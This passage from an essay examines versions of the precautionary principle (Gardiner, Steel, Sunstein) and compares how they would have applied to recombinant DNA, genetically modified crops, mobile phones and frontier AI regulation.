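In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle based on the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, regardless of probabilities. Unrestricted, the rule would be absurdly strict. In the running example, it would rule out both technologies unless the benefit reached 100, because each might cause a loss of 100. Gardiner therefore applies it only under conditions taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker must have no usable probabilities,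 lose little by forgoing the possible gains, and face an unacceptable worst case. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

These conditions exclude most of the inventions on the critics' list. Forgoing electricity meant giving up a great deal, and ordering from an unfamiliar menu risks nothing unacceptable. But Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Many rules that usually disagree will all recommend a precaution that sacrifices almost nothing and prevents a catastrophe, so their agreement doesn't show which rule to follow in harder cases. In the running example, everyone would refuse a technology with a benefit of 0.05, since the expected harm is 0.1 even under the safe model. The disputes are about benefits between 0.1 and 1.9, where refusal might give up something valuable.

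*There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that the precautionary principle does not even match people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases, and that a few precautionary practices from navigation match them better. For frontier AI, the second condition is hard to meet. Secure containment may cost little enough to meet it, but a halt of several years would forgo large potential gains.

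### Steel's test for precautions

Steel keeps the principle general but limits which precautions it can justify. Each version combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. The precaution must be proportionate, which Steel defines by two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. *Efficiency* means that the regulator should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

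Early electric lighting illustrates the first requirement. A rule against anything that evidence linked to fatal fires would have banned electric lamps, but the ban would have kept people using candles and gas, which also start fatal fires. The rule therefore also counts against the ban, so the ban fails the requirement. A rule that called for insulation and fuses would meet it. Steel argues that severe climate change could cause catastrophic suffering for millions of people, while a carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which would not be catastrophic. A precautionary rule aimed at catastrophes can therefore support the tax consistently.

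Steel rejects two easier solutions to Sunstein's problem. Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only against the danger it targets, so that giving surgical patients antibiotics counts as precaution against infection even if it encourages resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious side effect. Others argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But regulating is itself an action, so this distinction could equally count against the regulator.

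The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, points out that Steel never says what makes an outcome catastrophic, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. Without such a definition, two regulators can apply the consistency test to the same ban and disagree. Manson also worries about counting the same harm two or three times. Under Steel's approach, scientists studying a modified crop may demand stronger evidence of safety because mistakes would be serious, and regulators may then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' already cautious report.

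### Catastrophes and far-fetched disasters

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports measures against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe. Politicians may delay action because its costs come now and its benefits much later. And some dangers are ambiguous.

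Only the third reason supports a novelty premium. The first two correct mistakes that people also make about old dangers, such as earthquakes, and a regulator that maximizes expected value would want to correct them anyway. The Volokh Conspiracy complains that Sunstein's alternatives to the general principle seem somewhat ad hoc. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to ambiguity. If so, the case for precaution may be stronger but the case for a novelty premium is weaker, because a risk-averse regulator will also be strict about a well-understood reactor.

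Another way to narrow the principle is to reserve it for ruin. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* contrasts irreversible ruin, such as extinction, with local risks that don't spread, such as the serious but limited risk to someone crossing a road. Under this test, electricity would not face stricter limits, because its accidents stay local. But people have to agree on which harms can spread without limit. In 2014 Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues used this kind of test to argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops, a conclusion that many plant scientists rejected.

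All these principles need some way to exclude far-fetched stories. Sunstein notes that even the strong form requires a minimum of scientific plausibility, since nobody thinks that one person's alarm is enough. The threshold should depend on whether the evidence supports a credible account of how the harm would come about, not on the size of the probability. A rule that ignored all chances below 1% would miss a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which amounts to one expected death and which Sunstein thinks deserves extremely serious attention.

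Steel points out that a threshold doesn't solve the paralysis problem, because the harm from the precaution may pass the same threshold. A threshold can also let a small disagreement about a model's weight change the decision. Suppose a regulator applies maxmin to every model with a weight of at least 2%. The third model of the scientist in the earlier example, which puts the chance of harm at 5%, has a weight of 1%, so the regulator ignores it and the required benefit is 1.9. If its weight rose to 2%, the required benefit would jump to 5.0. The smooth ambiguity model has no such jump, because it gives each model influence in proportion to its weight.

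### Four technologies, one test

The replies share the idea that a premium should depend on particular features of a technology, not just on whether it is new. The table applies four questions to three past technologies and frontier AI.

| Technology | How wide was the ambiguity? | What could people undo? | What would waiting have taught? | What would delay have cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Wide, with hardly any data | The experiments, but perhaps not the escape of a living organism | A lot, through contained tests | Little at first, since there were no products yet |
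| Genetically modified crops, 1990s | Moderate for food, wider for ecology | Planting, but not always the spread of genes or resistant pests | A lot about food, less about ecology | A moderate amount, and more for some crops |
| Mobile phones, 1990s | Fairly narrow for cancer | Use of the phones, but not any tumours | Little without many long-term users | A lot |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very wide for loss of control, narrower for everyday misuse | Hosting a model, usually, but not publishing its weights or losing control | Something, if tests are good and their lessons carry over | Possibly a great deal |

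In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The group worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or genes for drug resistance might escape and spread, though it acknowledged that it had not demonstrated any harm. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace the pause with containment that matched the suspected danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them.

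The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on this basis in 1976. Later tests, including some in which researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus, suggested much less danger than people had feared. The agency relaxed the rules substantially from 1979, and American regulators approved insulin made by the technique in 1982. None of the feared epidemics followed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the restrictions had been unnecessary. But he based that judgement on later evidence, and a few years of containment was a modest sacrifice for obtaining it.

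American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, while the European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. In 2016 the US National Academies found no convincing evidence that food from the crops then on sale was less safe than other food. The ecological worries were better founded, because weeds and insects had evolved resistance in many places, which is difficult to reverse. Withdrawing a crop also proved harder than planned. In 2000 a type of maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells, and officials kept testing grain for it for years.

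*Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2016) opens with the question of whether to reduce emissions from mobile phones in case they cause cancer. Scientists had reason from the start to doubt that they do, since radio waves carry too little energy to break the chemical bonds in DNA. The International Agency for Research on Cancer nevertheless classed radio waves as possibly carcinogenic in 2011. A review for the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten years of use. Waiting could not have answered the question quickly, because tumours can take many years to appear and researchers needed many users to study.

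The clearest danger from phones was distraction, especially while driving, and a delay to study radiation would not have reduced it. The four questions cover only harms that someone has thought of, and for a general-purpose technology these may not include the most important one.

### Foresight or hindsight?

Some of the entries in such a table could have been filled in at the time, although it's easier once the outcomes are known. In 1975 scientists knew that they had little data on recombinant DNA, that bacteria reproduce, that a laboratory could contain most tests and that no patients were yet waiting for a product. In the 1990s they knew that the radio waves from mobile phones were weak, that people could stop using the phones and that any cancers would take years to appear. What they knew in advance therefore supports a substantial premium for recombinant DNA and little or none for mobile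 phones.

These questions work less well for genetically modified crops. Supporters thought the ambiguity was narrow because the crops were small changes to familiar plants, while opponents thought it was wide, and the step irreversible, because a living organism could spread its genes. Asking about each harm separately would have helped, since feeding studies and chemical analysis can provide a lot of evidence about food safety but little about how insects will evolve over ten years. Even so, the answers would not have settled how much ecological change was acceptable.

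Nobody has the benefit of hindsight about frontier AI. A hosted chatbot is somewhat like the mobile phone, because the company can usually withdraw it and much of the evidence about it comes from use. Training a model that might escape control is closer to the recombinant DNA experiments of 1975. But AI developers compete far more intensely than biologists did then, and much of the biologists' money came from a public agency that could make containment a condition of its grants. People would also lose more from a delay, since they already use AI. Asilomar therefore supports matching containment to danger more than it supports expecting a voluntary pause to hold.

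### A premium that shrinks

How much lasting damage a premium does depends largely on whether it falls when the evidence is reassuring. For the maxmin regulator with weights from 30% to 70%, the premium starts at 0.36. A reassuring result from a test that is right 90% of the time lowers it to 0.19, and a second, independent one lowers it to 0.03. The required benefit is then only 0.15, so almost any useful technology would pass.

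Sunstein similarly suggests scaling the response to the evidence of harm. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. Combined with a premium that can fall, this scale means that regulation would follow a different course for each technology.

For recombinant DNA, this standard would have required roughly what happened, with strict containment at first and looser rules after the tests. For modified crops, it would have required food tests and isolated field trials before approval, then a much smaller premium for food as the results came in. Europe's pause was too broad by this standard because it did not distinguish between crops or between kinds of harm. Precautions against resistance should have lasted longer. American regulators required farmers growing insect-resistant crops to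 plant some ordinary ones nearby, so that resistant insects would breed with susceptible ones. This rule allowed farmers to use the technology while protecting the option of using it later.

For mobile phones, limits on exposure and long-term studies of users would have been enough. If those studies had found a rise in brain tumours, the regulator could have tightened the limits.

AI fits this pattern less well. Kaivanto doubts that regulators can test general-purpose models in a sandbox as they test narrower products, because a model has so many possible uses that nobody can credibly estimate the losses from wrongly approving or rejecting it. Each new generation of models also makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. Biologists in 1979 were still working with much the same bacteria as in 1975, so they could combine new test results with earlier ones. If results for one AI model reveal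 little about its successor, the premium will rise again with each release, and a rule meant to be temporary could become permanent. To avoid that, developers need tests whose results also apply to later models, and regulators need to say in advance which results would lower the premium.
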